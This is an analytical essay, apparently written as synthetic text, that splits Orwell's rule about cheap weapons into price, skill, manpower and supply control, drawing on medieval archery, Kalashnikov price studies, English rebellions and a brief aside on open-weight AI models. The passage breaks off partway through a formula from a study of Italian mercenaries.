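# Cheap weapons and popular power: separating cost, skill, manpower and control of supply

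## What Orwell's rule about cheap weapons combines

Writers on politics and war have long argued that cheap, simple weapons favour ordinary people and that costly ones favour tyrants. The best-known short statement of the idea is in George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the London weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, about ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. His rule is about whole periods of history, and it applies to muskets and battleships as well as the bomb. It uses the words "cheap" and "simple" to cover several different properties of a weapon. Those properties often go together, which is probably why the rule sounds right, but when a weapon has some of them but not others, it is unclear how the rule applies.

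Orwell starts by asking how hard atomic bombs are to manufacture, a question he thought the newspapers had neglected. While the bomb was still a rumour, he recalls, many people supposed that almost anybody would be able to build one once physicists had split the atom. That would have greatly reduced the state's power over the individual. President Truman's remarks after the war suggested instead that the bomb was fantastically expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to make it. Orwell expected the bomb to speed up a trend he already disliked, towards fewer and larger centres of power.

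Orwell's rule is that ages in which the dominant weapon is "expensive or difficult to make" tend to be ages of despotism, while the common people "have a chance" when it is "cheap and simple". He counts tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand-grenades as democratic ones. He calls the rule generally true but admits that there will be exceptions. He also says that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", a condition that people who repeat the rule tend to leave out.

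Orwell's historical evidence is mostly about guns. He thinks the flintlock musket made the American and French revolutions possible because it was fairly efficient and so simple that gunsmiths almost anywhere could make it. Next came the breech-loading rifle, which is loaded from the rear of the barrel. Orwell calls it "a comparatively complex thing", but still counts it as a democratic weapon because scores of countries could produce it and because it was cheap, easy to smuggle and economical of ammunition. The rifle therefore fails the simplicity half of his test, and Orwell relies on other grounds that the rule does not mention.

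### Four variables behind two adjectives

"Cheap" and "expensive" refer first to *unit price*, the cost of obtaining one weapon or one copy of a tool. Orwell joins price and difficulty of manufacture with "or", as if either were enough. Things that are hard to make are usually expensive too, but a government can give away an expensive missile, and the fighter who receives it then pays nothing for a weapon he could not have built.

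"Simple" is the more ambiguous of Orwell's two adjectives. In the essay it means simple to make, as the remark about the musket shows, but a reader can easily take it to mean simple to use, which is a separate property. The *skill requirement* of a weapon is the training a person needs to use it effectively. Orwell does not discuss training, and this weakens his list. The longbow was cheap and easy to make, but *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (Allen and Leeson, 2015) points out that a ruler who adopted it had to train large numbers of citizens to shoot. A peasant who first picked one up during a revolt would have had little chance.

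Most of what Orwell adds about the rifle concerns *supply control*, the power to withhold production, ammunition, parts, repair or replacement. His three remarks each describe a different limit on that power. If scores of countries make rifles, no single government can stop a buyer by refusing to sell. If rifles are easy to smuggle, a government that refuses to sell will have trouble stopping them at the border. If a rifle uses little ammunition, its owner can keep fighting for longer after somebody cuts off the supply of cartridges. "Difficult to make" also concerns supply control, at least partly, because a weapon that is difficult to make has few makers, who can agree not to sell it.

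Old legislation sometimes separated skill from supply more carefully than Orwell did. Wadge's *Medieval Arrowheads from Oxfordshire* (2008) describes Henry VIII's statute of 1542 as an attempt both to enforce archery practice and to ensure the supply of bows and arrows. Solving one of these problems would not have solved the other.

Orwell's wording at least partly covers price, skill and supply, but it leaves out the fourth variable, the *manpower requirement*, which is the number of people a ruler needs in order to fight or to govern by force. He counts the states that could wage war on the grand scale, five in 1939 and only three by 1945. He mentions population once, near the end, where he allows that slow demographic changes might upset the balance between the great powers. He never asks how many subjects a ruler must put into the field to use muskets or bombing planes.

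Muskets and bombers differ in the manpower they require at least as much as they do in price. An eighteenth-century king needed tens of thousands of men to carry muskets, and he had to recruit them, feed them and keep them from deserting. A bomber force needs crews, mechanics and a great many factory workers, but far fewer armed people willing to face a crowd. This suggests a rival explanation of Orwell's own history, in which the age of the musket may have been good for democracy more because rulers needed mass armies than because a farmer could afford a gun. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski built a theory on roughly this idea, centred on the *military participation ratio*, the share of a population used in war.

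The two explanations lead to the same prediction for France in the 1790s, so the French case can't show which is right. Their predictions differ for a weapon that is cheap and also lets a ruler manage with few soldiers. Orwell's wording implies that such a weapon should help the common people. But if the number of fighters matters, it should hurt them, because the ruler no longer has to ask them for anything.

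### What the common people have a chance of

Orwell does not define the "chance" that cheap weapons give ordinary people. Here it means *popular leverage*, their ability to make rulers concede something by refusing service or by armed revolt. The concession might be a lower tax, an end to conscription, a parliament or the vote.

*Refusal* is leverage that comes from withholding work or military service that the ruler needs, as when conscripts stay at home or dockers will not load a troopship. It doesn't require weapons, but it works only if the ruler needs the people who refuse, so it depends on the manpower requirement. *Revolt* is leverage that comes from being able to fight the ruler, or credibly threaten to. Cost, skill and control of supply matter more directly here, since rebels have to get weapons, know how to use them and keep them supplied. Orwell writes almost entirely about revolt.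 The musket is a poor case for telling the two channels apart because it can serve both, in the army of a king who depends on his infantry and in the hands of the people who might rise against him.

The threat of revolt can also influence which weapons a ruler allows. Allen and Leeson argue that the rulers of France and Scotland kept to an inferior weapon, the crossbow, because they feared that usurping nobles could organise a population of trained archers into a rebellion. A cheap weapon in many hands may therefore put a different lord on the throne without much changing the archers' own position.

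Orwell treats two outcomes, democracy and national independence, as one. He calls the period of the musket and the rifle the great age "of democracy and of national self-determination". His examples for the rifle are Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and Tibetans, who could "put up a fight for their independence, sometimes with success". These examples concern independence rather than voting. The Boer republics of southern Africa fought the British Empire with modern rifles, but only white men could vote in them. Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent under an unelected emperor.

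Evidence that a weapon keeps rebels alive is weak evidence that it gives ordinary people a say in government, because surviving as a guerrilla force and winning the vote require different things. To survive, guerrillas need enough weapons, recruits and hiding places to escape destruction. The ruler may lose a mountain range, or spend heavily to hold it, and still tax and govern the cities as before. To win the vote, people who mostly live under the ruler's control have to make him share power, which takes either something he needs from them or a threat serious enough to remove him. Guerrilla survival can lead to the vote, but it can also last for decades without doing so, and a guerrilla army that takes the capital may be no more willing to hold elections than the government it replaced.

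Orwell partly saw this. Near the end of the essay, he imagines an atomic bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock. He thinks it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state, or it might have plunged everyone "back into barbarism". The state is weaker in both cases, but it takes some further step for the common people to benefit.

### Five weapons on the four variables

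Five weapons are enough to show that the variables do not rise and fall together. The ratings below are rough judgements that compare each weapon with other arms of its time. A high rating for supply control means someone other than the user can easily withhold the weapon or what it needs.

| Weapon | Unit price | Skill requirement | Manpower requirement | Supply control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | Low | High | Medium: small field armies, but many men in training | Low |
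| Crossbow | Medium | Low | Low to medium: rulers could hire specialists | Medium |
| Musket | Low | Low to medium | High: massed infantry | Medium: many gunmakers, but states could try to control powder |
| Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile | Medium to high | Medium | Low: one person can fire it | High |
| Atomic bomb | Very high | Very high | Low: few people can deliver it | Very high |

The crossbow and the longbow don't fit on a single scale from democratic to tyrannical. The crossbow cost more and was harder to make, but it was easier to use. Ralph Payne-Gallwey, whose history of the weapon includes the chapter *Shortbow, Longbow, and Crossbow*, describes crossbows as "easily manipulated" and records that the English hired Genoese and Gascon crossbowmen until about 1480. A ruler with money could hire a ready-made force of crossbowmen, but he could not buy a nation of archers. The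 longbow is also hard to rate for manpower, because many men had to practise but only a modest number took the field. Allen and Leeson note that small armies of archers and dismounted men-at-arms regularly beat larger ones.

The musket and the longbow look similar in price but very different in the training they require. The musket also has the highest manpower rating of the five weapons, so Orwell's favourite example combines a cheap gun with a ruler who needs many men to carry such guns. Determining whether the low price or the ruler's need for men helped the common people requires cases where only one of the two is present.

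The shoulder-fired missile is the hardest of the five to place by Orwell's rule. It "gives claws to the weak", in Orwell's phrase, because one person can carry it, smuggle it and bring down a helicopter worth many times its price. But it is a guided missile, and only about twenty-five countries make such weapons. Its price doesn't settle the question either. The American Stinger cost $38,000 in 1980 for the missile alone. Black-market sellers have sold older missiles for as little as $5,000, while a recent Polish model costs about a million euros for a launcher and three missiles. To a guerrilla who has run out of missiles, these prices matter less than whether somebody will send more. A defender of Orwell could fairly reply that his rule covers only the dominant weapon of an age, which the shoulder-fired missile has never been. But Orwell's own list includes the longbow, which was not dominant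 outside England.

The missile also shows why Orwell's condition about an "answer" deserves more attention than it gets. Engineers have built aircraft-mounted lasers that mislead the seeker of an incoming missile. These make the aircraft safer without making the missile more expensive, harder to use or harder to buy. A weapon can therefore score well on all four variables and still be ineffective against the ruler's own forces.

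The atomic bomb, at the far end of the table, fits the rule almost perfectly because it is expensive, difficult to make and owned by only a few states. A ruler who has the bomb needs few people to deliver it, and his opponents can neither buy nor build one. Because all these properties occur together, we cannot tell from the bomb which one weakens popular power.

People are asking the question again about artificial intelligence, sometimes in Orwell's terms. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, recalls that ChatGPT looked to him like a tank when it appeared in November 2022. By August 2025 Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, saw reasons to hope that language models would end up more like muskets, including the progress of open models. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose weights anyone may download and run. The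 weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine what the model produces. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues that open-weight models let a dissident plan a protest on her own laptop without sending her questions to a company that the authorities can pressure. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the assistants that activists need. Running a trained model to get answers is called *inference*. Both training and inference require *compute*, meaning chips and data centres. Orwell hoped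 in 1945 for a method of fighting "not dependent on huge concentrations of industrial plant", but AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. A copy of the weights may cost nothing, but as NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* observes, every downloaded model still needs a graphics processor, and most of those come from one company, Nvidia.

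## Price: what a weapon costs and who pays

"Cheap" can refer to at least four different prices. The price of obtaining a weapon may be a small part of what it costs to use, as when a free download needs an expensive chip, and someone other than the person fighting may pay for it.

### Four prices

The simplest measure of a weapon's cost is its purchase price, but even that usually varies. The usual example of a cheap weapon is the Kalashnikov assault rifle, a 1947 Soviet design that many countries have copied. According to Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007), a copy cost about $40 to make in China, a buyer of a thousand or more Russian rifles paid about $180 each, and a single Romanian rifle cost $439 from an American online shop. On these figures, a government equipping an army pays less than half as much per rifle as a citizen buying one.

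Whether ordinary people can afford a weapon also depends on its price relative to their income. Between 1986 and 2005 a Kalashnikov cost $156 on average in Africa and $927 in Western Europe. The lowest income per head in the survey's data was about $80 a year. At that income $156 is almost two years' earnings, while a European on $25,000 a year earns $927 in about two weeks.

A weapon also costs money to keep in use. A warhorse needs feed in peacetime as well as in war, and its owner must pay for stabling, a groom and eventually another horse. A knight who received one as a gift would still need the income from an estate to keep it. Apart from ammunition, a Kalashnikov costs little to keep. Its designers meant soldiers to be able to repair it while wearing thick gloves, and it can last up to 50 years.

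Finally, pay and food for a whole force can cost more than its arms. The Magna Carta Project describes how King John of England made some of his debtors settle by paying for groups of knights, whose wages were likely to exceed the debts. Suppose a commander today buys 1,000 rifles at $180 each and spends $2 a day on food and pay for each fighter. The rifles cost $180,000 once, and the fighters cost $730,000 every year. Halving the price of the rifle would reduce the first year's bill by only about a tenth. The purchase price matters much more to a man who defends his own village and eats at home.

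The people who use a weapon may not be the ones who buy it, as with a donated missile. Poor citizens rowed the Athenian trireme, a warship that none of them could have bought. In the Libyan war of 2011, however, many rebels had to pay for their rifles. The journalist C. J. Chivers, quoted by The Firearm Blog, reported that much of the money went to fellow Libyans who stayed away from the fighting. This angered the people who were taking the risks.

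### From an affordable weapon to a concession

The argument that cheap weapons give ordinary people power depends on three steps, none of them automatic: people who can afford a weapon must own it, owners must be able to use it against their rulers, and that ability must lead the rulers to concede something.

People who can afford a weapon may still not own one, because governments can enforce a ban on ownership. The highest price in the Small Arms Survey data is $6,000, in Japan in the late 1990s, and the lowest is $12, in Angola a few years earlier. Many Japanese households could have paid $6,000 more easily than a poor Angolan family could have paid $12, but very few Japanese households own a gun. Effective regulation raises the price of an illegal rifle and also deters people who could pay it.

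People who own weapons don't necessarily use them against a ruler either. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, somebody left caches of Kalashnikovs around the country for citizens to use against the incoming forces. Killicoat and Chivers describe in the Small Arms Survey chapter how Iraqis hoarded these rifles and then sold them. The enemy was a foreign army rather than the Iraqis' own ruler, but people can also own rifles without joining a revolt. Rebels also need training, leaders and some confidence that their neighbours will join them.

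Cheap weapons are cheap for the ruler too, and he can buy in bulk. Someone who agrees with Orwell could answer that the ruler could already afford to arm his soldiers, so a fall in price makes more difference to people who previously had nothing. This is probably the best argument for taking price seriously, but it applies only where price was what stopped people from arming themselves. Once most households can afford a rifle, a further fall in price should do little for them.

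The last step, from a credible threat to a concession, depends on the ruler's other options. He may give way, but he may also hire more soldiers, confiscate the weapons or fight. The barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 had horses, armour and castles that were among the most expensive military equipment in England. Their victory also benefited people with much cheaper arms, because Clause 16 limited the service a lord could demand for all free holdings of land, not just those that owed a knight's service.

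### The same rifle in a shop and in an arsenal

In a thought experiment, the same model of rifle costs $200 in two countries of the same size, but different people keep it. In one, shops sell the rifle, and 100,000 people buy one, keep it at home and drill together at weekends. In the other, the state buys 100,000 rifles, issues them to conscripts for the same amount of drill, and locks them in an arsenal at night.

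Suppose both governments cancel the next election one evening. In the first country, people who object can meet that night with their rifles. In the second, they must get past the guards at the arsenal or wait until morning, when the government can keep the doors shut. Both countries have the same rifle prices, number of rifles and training, but people in the first have much more leverage through revolt.

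The conscripts pay nothing for their rifles, so the rifle is cheaper for its users in the country where they have less leverage. This further weakens the argument from affordability. The conscripts may still have leverage through refusal, but that doesn't depend on the rifle's price. State control of rifles also lasts only as long as the state can guard its arsenals. Crowds looted Albania's in March 1997, and after that it mattered little whether a rifle was state-owned or private.

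### The Assize of Arms and the Qin crossbow

*The Assize of Arms (1181)*, issued by Henry II of England, required free men to equip themselves according to their wealth. A layman with goods or rents worth 16 marks (a mark was two-thirds of a pound) had to have a shirt of mail, a helmet, a shield and a lance. At 10 marks he needed lighter armour and a lance. Townsmen and all other free men needed a padded coat, an iron cap and a lance. This moved the cost of weapons from the treasury to the subjects and adjusted it to what each could pay.

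The men kept these arms at home and left them to their heirs, and their lords could not take them away. But Henry attached conditions that limited the leverage English freemen could gain over him by owning affordable weapons. Each man swore to bear his arms in the king's service and at his command. He could not sell, lend or pawn them, and a townsman with more than the required set had to give the surplus to someone who would use it for the king. Henry also ordered Jews to give up any mail armour they owned, and he excluded the unfree from the oath. The encyclopedia entry *Arms, Assize of* explains that travelling justices enrolled the names of everyone liable and had local juries assess their wealth. The king therefore had a list of who should own which weapons, and he threatened to punish those who failed to get them "not merely on their lands or chattels, but on their limbs".

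Henry's orders show that people can pay for their own weapons as a duty, a kind of tax in equipment, and that a strong king could think this safe. We can't tell from the orders how many men complied, or whether any later used their lances to win a concession.

Qin, the state that unified China in 221 BC, is closer to the second country. In *Crossbows and imperial craft organisation*, Li, Bevan and colleagues (2014) studied 216 bronze crossbow triggers from the pits of the Terracotta Army, the clay soldiers buried to guard the first emperor's tomb. They note that a crossbow took less skill and strength to use than a composite bow. In Orwell's terms, that should have made it a fairly promising weapon for the common people.

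The researchers measured the three main parts of each trigger and sorted them into types. The types could have combined in 48 ways, but eight combinations account for 208 of the 216 triggers. This suggests that small teams worked to common standards, casting and assembling one batch before starting the next. Some triggers carry a character that probably refers to a government workshop. Similar triggers also lay close together in the pit, as they would if workers had stored them by batch in an arsenal before moving them to the tomb. Li and colleagues see this as a small-scale example of the Qin Empire's close political and economic control more widely.

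Nobody knows what these crossbows cost. Their low price is inferred from standardised production in quantity, and weapons for a tomb may have been supplied differently from weapons for a field army. Still, the evidence fits an autocracy that could equip large numbers of men with an easily used weapon while keeping its manufacture, and perhaps its storage, under official control. The Qin dynasty collapsed within a few years of the emperor's death in 210 BC, after conscripts began a revolt. But the revolt is hard to attribute to the price of crossbows, and it ended with another dynasty of emperors.

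### Killicoat's study of rifle prices

Cases like these can show that price and leverage sometimes diverge, but not how often. The economist Phillip Killicoat made the best-known attempt to measure the effects of cheap weapons across many countries. For *Weaponomics* (2006), his master's thesis at Oxford, he built a dataset of Kalashnikov prices, and he reported a version of the results in the Small Arms Survey chapter a year later.

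The chapter's data are 326 prices from 115 countries, in four five-year periods between 1986 and 2005. Each is a price that a non-government buyer paid or was quoted. More than half come from an archive of documents on the black market in small arms, and most of the rest from earlier Small Arms Survey research and the American agency that regulates firearms.

Killicoat first asked what makes rifles cheap or expensive. His model has the form

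P = b₀ + b₁I + b₂M + b₃R + b₄S + e

where P is the price in a given country and period, I is income, M is people's motivation to buy, R is the strength of regulation, S is the cost of supply, and e is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The coefficients b₁ to b₄ measure how price changes with each factor. He could not observe most of these directly, so he used substitutes, such as distance from Moscow for the cost of transport. Rifles were more expensive where government was more effective, and cheaper in Africa, where borders are easier to cross, and in countries whose neighbours spent heavily on their armies. The collapse of the Soviet Union made no clear difference. None of the versions in the chapter explains more than 18 per cent of the variation in price.

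Killicoat then added the price of rifles to a standard statistical model of civil war, which already included factors such as income. Lower prices were associated with a higher risk of war. He estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the average world price would reduce the risk by about 0.5 per cent, roughly the effect of making people 0.5 per cent richer. The 0.5 per cent could mean a share of the existing risk or percentage points. For a country with a 6 per cent chance of a war starting in a five-year period, about the average in his data, the risk would fall to 5.97 per cent on the first reading, a tiny effect, or to 5.5 per cent on the second, a modest one.

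There are several reasons to be careful with the estimate:

- **The prices are rough.** About 92 per cent of the rifles were used, but Killicoat could not take their condition into account, a weakness that The Firearm Blog also criticises. Some entries may not be independent either. India and Bangladesh have identical prices in all three periods with data, and so do Brunei and Singapore in all four.
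- **The sample is small and uneven.** Countries with wars, or near them, have more prices than others. Killicoat used a cut-down version of the civil war model because the full one would have left him only 106 observations.
- **Cause and effect are hard to separate.** Wars leave behind surplus rifles, which lower prices, and a country that has just had one war may be at risk of another for unrelated reasons. Killicoat tried several techniques to isolate the effect of price and reported that the result survived.

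Later researchers have collected better prices. For Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch* (2013), local contacts asked dealers in Lebanon, Pakistan and Somalia for prices every month between February 2011 and September 2012. In Pakistan, a reportedly Russian-made Kalashnikov cost from $760 second-hand to almost $1,900 new, while a locally made copy cost $140. A single national price for "a Kalashnikov" hides these differences. A high price can also be a sign that people expect a war. The survey reports that the price of an AK-47 in Afghanistan tripled during 2012, as people prepared for the withdrawal of NATO troops.

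In an undergraduate thesis, *Do Weapons Make Warfare?*, Barrett (2017) tested the link again with a new set of estimated prices. He found that falls in price were followed by more intense fighting the next year, but that prices also rose before civil wars began. To test whether cheap weapons cause wars, he needed a factor that affects war only through weapon prices. He tried a country's distance from disrupted weapons stockpiles, but concluded that it did not meet this condition and that he had not proved causation. In *Illicit Small Arms Prices*, Marsh and McDougal (2020) have since assembled two more datasets, one of single transactions and one of yearly prices by country, which should allow better tests.

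The price of the same type of weapon can also change a great deal within one country. For Somalia, Killicoat gives $160 in 2001–05, dealers' prices from Mogadishu in 2011–12 average $731, and Global Initiative's *Price of civil war* (2022) gives about $1,450 for Russian and Chinese assault rifles. The sources use different methods, so these figures do not form a proper series. Even if they did, a ninefold rise in price would be poor evidence that Somali rulers had become nine times safer from their subjects.

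How rebels get their weapons may matter as much as what they pay. *Conflict Specific Capital* links the form a civil war takes to how armed groups acquire arms, which depends partly on who controls the process. A fighter who brings his own rifle can take it home, but one who gets it from his commander may have to give it back.

Killicoat's study is therefore some evidence that cheap rifles make civil war more likely, though we don't know by how much, but it isn't evidence that they give ordinary people more say in government. He counted any conflict that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year, whether the rebels wanted elections, a separate state or the presidency for their own commander, and whether or not they got it. If a ruler gave his subjects the vote because he feared their rifles, as Orwell's rule predicts, the case would appear in the data as peace.

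Rifles tended to cost more in countries with more democratic accountability, the opposite of what a simple version of the rule implies. In 2001–05 a Kalashnikov cost $1,500 in Britain and $30 in Angola. Killicoat argues that accountable governments are better at enforcing their gun laws, so the pattern shouldn't be taken to mean that expensive rifles produce democracy.

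## Skill: how long training takes and who has it

A recruit can learn to fire a Kalashnikov in a day or two, but learning to shoot a medieval war bow took years. Weapons and Warfare quotes a law the Scottish Parliament passed in 1424 requiring all men to make themselves archers from the age of twelve.

### Individual, collective and technical skill

An archer's skill is mostly individual. He builds strength and accuracy through years of practice, and he keeps both when he leaves the army. A king can take his bow, but the archer can make or borrow another.

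Pikemen have fairly little to learn individually, but they must train as a group, under someone whose orders they will follow. A pike is a very long spear, and a man who carries one alone is easy to kill. Several hundred pikemen can stop a cavalry charge if they keep their places and turn together. If the ruler breaks up the company, its members still have their training but can't do much with it.

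Archers often depended on the drill of the soldiers fighting alongside them. The London Review of Books' *Crécy* describes an English victory over the Scots in which the English line held while archers shot from the flanks. The Scots pressed inwards to escape the arrows while their reserves pushed in from behind, and more of them died in the crush than at English hands. The English then opened lanes in their line for forty German horsemen, which would have been very hard without drill or officers whose orders carried clearly.

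Gunnery and weapon repair take technical skill, but an army needs only a few people who have it, much as one person can set up an AI model for many others to use. A ruler can pay a few gunners well enough to keep them loyal, though rebels also need to win over only a few.

### Why an easy weapon can help either side

Orwell's case for simple weapons is that more people can fight when weapons require little skill. But a low skill requirement also helps the ruler replace soldiers who refuse to serve. Suppose 5,000 soldiers go home in spring and demand lower taxes before they will return. If training a replacement takes two weeks, the ruler can ignore them and have another army by summer, especially if he can conscript. If it takes ten years, he has to bargain, unless he can hire foreigners who already have the skill.

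A weapon that is easy to learn therefore tends to give people more leverage through revolt and less through refusal. When a weapon is hard to learn, it matters more who has the skill. If tens of thousands of farmers can shoot, the king can't confiscate their ability and will struggle to do without it. If only a few hundred armoured horsemen or gunners have the skill, they can bargain with him and may demand privileges at the farmers' expense.

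### The longbow puzzle

Allen and Leeson ask why only England relied on the longbow, which they consider the best missile weapon in Europe for over a century. Their first example is the Battle of Halidon Hill on 19 July 1333, where about 15,000 Scots attacked an English army of 8,000. Allen and Leeson report that thousands of Scots died and only 14 Englishmen. Outnumbered English armies kept winning with the longbow until 1428, yet France and Scotland kept using the crossbow. The French and the Scots had seen the longbow at close range, and it cost less than the crossbow, so neither ignorance nor expense can explain their choice.

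Their explanation is that kings feared nobles would turn trained archers against them, so choosing a weapon meant trading external security against internal security. The same weapon could therefore suit one king and not another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that adopting the longbow cuts a king's risk of losing his throne to a foreign army from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. In a settled kingdom, it might also raise the risk of a successful rebellion from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, and the king would be safer with the longbow. In a divided kingdom, it might raise that risk from 10 per cent to 30 per cent, and he would be safer with a less effective weapon.

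Allen and Leeson predict that politically stable kingdoms will adopt the longbow and unstable ones will not. They test this by comparing political stability, reliance on missile weapons and relative wealth between countries and over time. Wealth is a useful check because Scotland, the poorest of the three kingdoms, still kept using the more expensive weapon.

The broad pattern fits the argument that England was more stable than Scotland and France. Edward III of England faced no serious noble rebellion between taking power for himself in 1330 and his death in 1377. Scotland had two rival royal families in the 1330s, and France fell into civil war in the early fifteenth century. England was not especially stable either, since Edward II was deposed in 1327 and Richard II in 1399, but the argument needs England only to be more stable than the other two. Three kingdoms is a very small sample,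 though, and many other differences between England and its neighbours could produce the same pattern.

The French and Scottish kings tried to create trained archers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they feared them. The Scottish law of 1424 applied to all men. In France, Charles VII's ordinance of 28 April 1448, the subject of TIFAM's *One Bowman from Every Parish* (2026), required each parish to supply an archer. Weapons and Warfare describes both kings' efforts as failures. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the kings wanted archers but could not produce in a few years a skill that English villages had built up over generations.

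*Guns and Goddams* is more favourable to the French effort. It says that the English led in both infantry and artillery in the 1410s, but that the French had taken the lead by 1449–50. The French drove the English out of Normandy with their parish archers (*francs-archers*) and with guns that they used both in the field and in sieges.

Allen and Leeson's theory can account for Charles VII's archers. By 1448 he was more secure than he had been as a young king, and he called for only one archer per parish. His officials could know each archer by name, while the other villagers remained unskilled. He may have gained most of the military benefit of mass training with little of the political risk. The Scottish law is harder to reconcile with the theory, because James I wanted every man to practise even though his own position was insecure, and conspirators murdered him in 1437.

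### How much of the theory depends on price

An earlier conference version of Allen and Leeson's abstract mentions only price and ease of manufacture, and the published one adds mass training.

The theory needs the training requirement to explain why adopting the longbow would have been dangerous for the king. Because bows were cheap, a French noble could have had them made for his tenants whatever weapon the royal army carried, but he couldn't quickly get tenants who knew how to shoot. A king who adopted the longbow would have trained those tenants for him through years of compulsory practice.

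The king can't easily reverse that decision because longbows are cheap and easy to make. If a longbow had cost as much as a warhorse, he could have trained archers with royal bows and locked the bows in an arsenal afterwards. But craftsmen could make cheap replacements, so confiscating bows would not have worked for long. He has this problem because archery takes years to learn and people can quickly replace a bow.

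The crossbow was quicker to learn than the longbow, but more expensive and harder to make. If the crossbow was safe for a king, it was because of its price and the difficulty of making it, since rebels could have learned to use it quickly. Because the two weapons differ in both price and training, comparing them can't show how much of the danger came from each.

### Was the longbow good enough, and were there enough archers?

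The French refusal of the longbow is puzzling only if the weapon was clearly better. DeVries (1997), in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, disputes the belief, common among historians since at least the sixteenth century, that the longbow won many of England's battles by itself. Halidon Hill gives some grounds for doubt. The Scots were climbing a hill towards armoured men-at-arms, and mounted English knights chased them down as they fled. The figure of 14 English dead also looks like a victor's exaggeration. If the longbow was only somewhat better, the French gave up less by refusing it, and habit or the difficulty of training could explain their choice even if they had little fear of rebellion.

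A second doubt is whether England had enough archers to threaten anyone at home. The Bowyers' Company's *Longbow Origins Before Crecy* puts the number of archers in Henry V's army at Agincourt in 1415 at 6,000 to 7,000. England had over two million people, so this was about three in every thousand. But medieval rebels did not need large numbers to be dangerous. Jack Cade's rebellion, which occupied London in 1450, mobilised at least 4,000 men.

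Only about 400 of the Agincourt archers were Welsh, and Wales had been in revolt from 1400 to 1410. Henry may have been unwilling to arm men who had recently fought the English Crown. Allen and Leeson attribute similar caution to the kings of France and Scotland. Wales may also have had fewer men to offer after ten years of war.

### What English rebels did with their training

Hodgkins (2018), in *‘Arrayed as if for War’*, examines the arms, training and tactics of English rebels between 1381 and 1554. Hodgkins argues that they were much better prepared than the badly armed peasants historians have often described, whom professional soldiers easily scattered, and attributes this preparation largely to the Crown.

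The Statute of Winchester of 1285 gave able-bodied men between 16 and 60 military duties according to their wealth, and in 1363 Edward III urged his poorer subjects to train with weapons. Bridport in Dorset had no bows at its muster in 1319 but a large stock of them by 1458. In 1381 rebels angry about taxes and labour laws carried bows, swords and axes. When one of the king's party struck down their leader, Wat Tyler, at Smithfield, they began to bend their bows, but Richard II talked them out of shooting. Some of them may already have fought in France or at sea. The name William Roger appears both among the accused rebels of Essex and in a 1378 record of naval archers, although Hodgkins cannot prove that they were the same man.

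The militia also taught people to organise. Village constables and bailiffs, whose job was to keep order, raised men for the revolt of 1381. Rebels rang church bells, lit beacons and gathered at the militia's usual mustering grounds, such as Mousehold Heath outside Norwich, which they used in both 1381 and 1549. At North Walsham in 1381 the rebels dug a ditch around their position and protected their rear with carts. By 1549 rebels also had access to technical skill. Those of Devon and Cornwall bombarded a royal camp at dawn, and the king's commander later reported capturing fifteen of their guns.

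Some of this evidence needs care, because hostile chroniclers exaggerated the size of rebel armies and prosecutors used formulaic legal language when they described rebels as "armed and arrayed in warlike manner". Hodgkins acknowledges both problems but finds that chronicles, letters and court records broadly agree. The government also sent defeated rebels of 1549 and 1554 to serve in its garrisons around Calais, which is probably better evidence.

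The largest risings won promises that the king then broke. Richard II granted Tyler's demands in 1381 and withdrew the concessions once he had assembled enough soldiers. In 1536 the Pilgrimage of Grace, a northern rising against Henry VIII's religious and financial policies, gathered an estimated 40,000 fighters. Henry could not beat them in the field, so his representatives held out the prospect of a parliament to consider their grievances. The parliament never met, and the king arrested the leaders after smaller outbreaks the next year. A force of trained men could frighten a king into agreeing, but the rebels had no way to hold him to the agreement after they went home. The 1381 revolt, which a poll tax had set off, may have had one lasting effect, since Parliament did not grant another general poll tax for the rest of the century.

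When the Crown did fight, as it did against the Norfolk rebels in 1549, its soldiers had newer weapons and more experience and discipline. The Earl of Warwick's army consisted of cavalry, gunners and infantry with pikes and firearms, and it included foreign mercenaries hired for a war in Scotland. The rebels relied mainly on bows and bills (staff weapons adapted from a farm tool). Hodgkins gives more weight to the royal soldiers' experience and discipline than to their weapons. The rebels had plenty of individual skill, but the Crown could hire outsiders with better collective drill.

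Trained subjects also had some leverage because they could refuse to fight for their ruler. In 1554 Sir Thomas Wyatt led a rebellion in Kent against Queen Mary, and she sent part of the London militia to help suppress it. At Rochester these well-equipped and disciplined men joined Wyatt. But Mary had other soldiers, who defeated him outside London.

### Mercenaries in Florence and Venice

In many Italian city-states, hired companies replaced citizen soldiers between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries. The companies consisted of foreigners who fought for a living, usually on contracts of two to six months. One, the English White Company, could raise 10,000 men. In *The golden age of mercenaries*, Leeson and Piano (2020) ask why rulers hired mercenaries when everyone knew they looted the countryside and changed sides for money.

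Their answer resembles the explanation of the longbow puzzle. Mercenaries robbed rulers but rarely wanted to replace them, while citizen soldiers had both a reason and the means to do so. In 1250 the citizen militia of Florence overthrew the government and installed the city's first popular government, and Genoa's militia did the same in 1257. These are clearer cases of leverage through revolt than any involving the English archers, although the new regimes represented the leading guilds more than the poor.

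Leeson and Piano turn the trade-off into a model. A ruler chooses *c*, the share of citizens in his army, to maximise

[1 − c(1 − g)] × w[1 − v(1 − c)]

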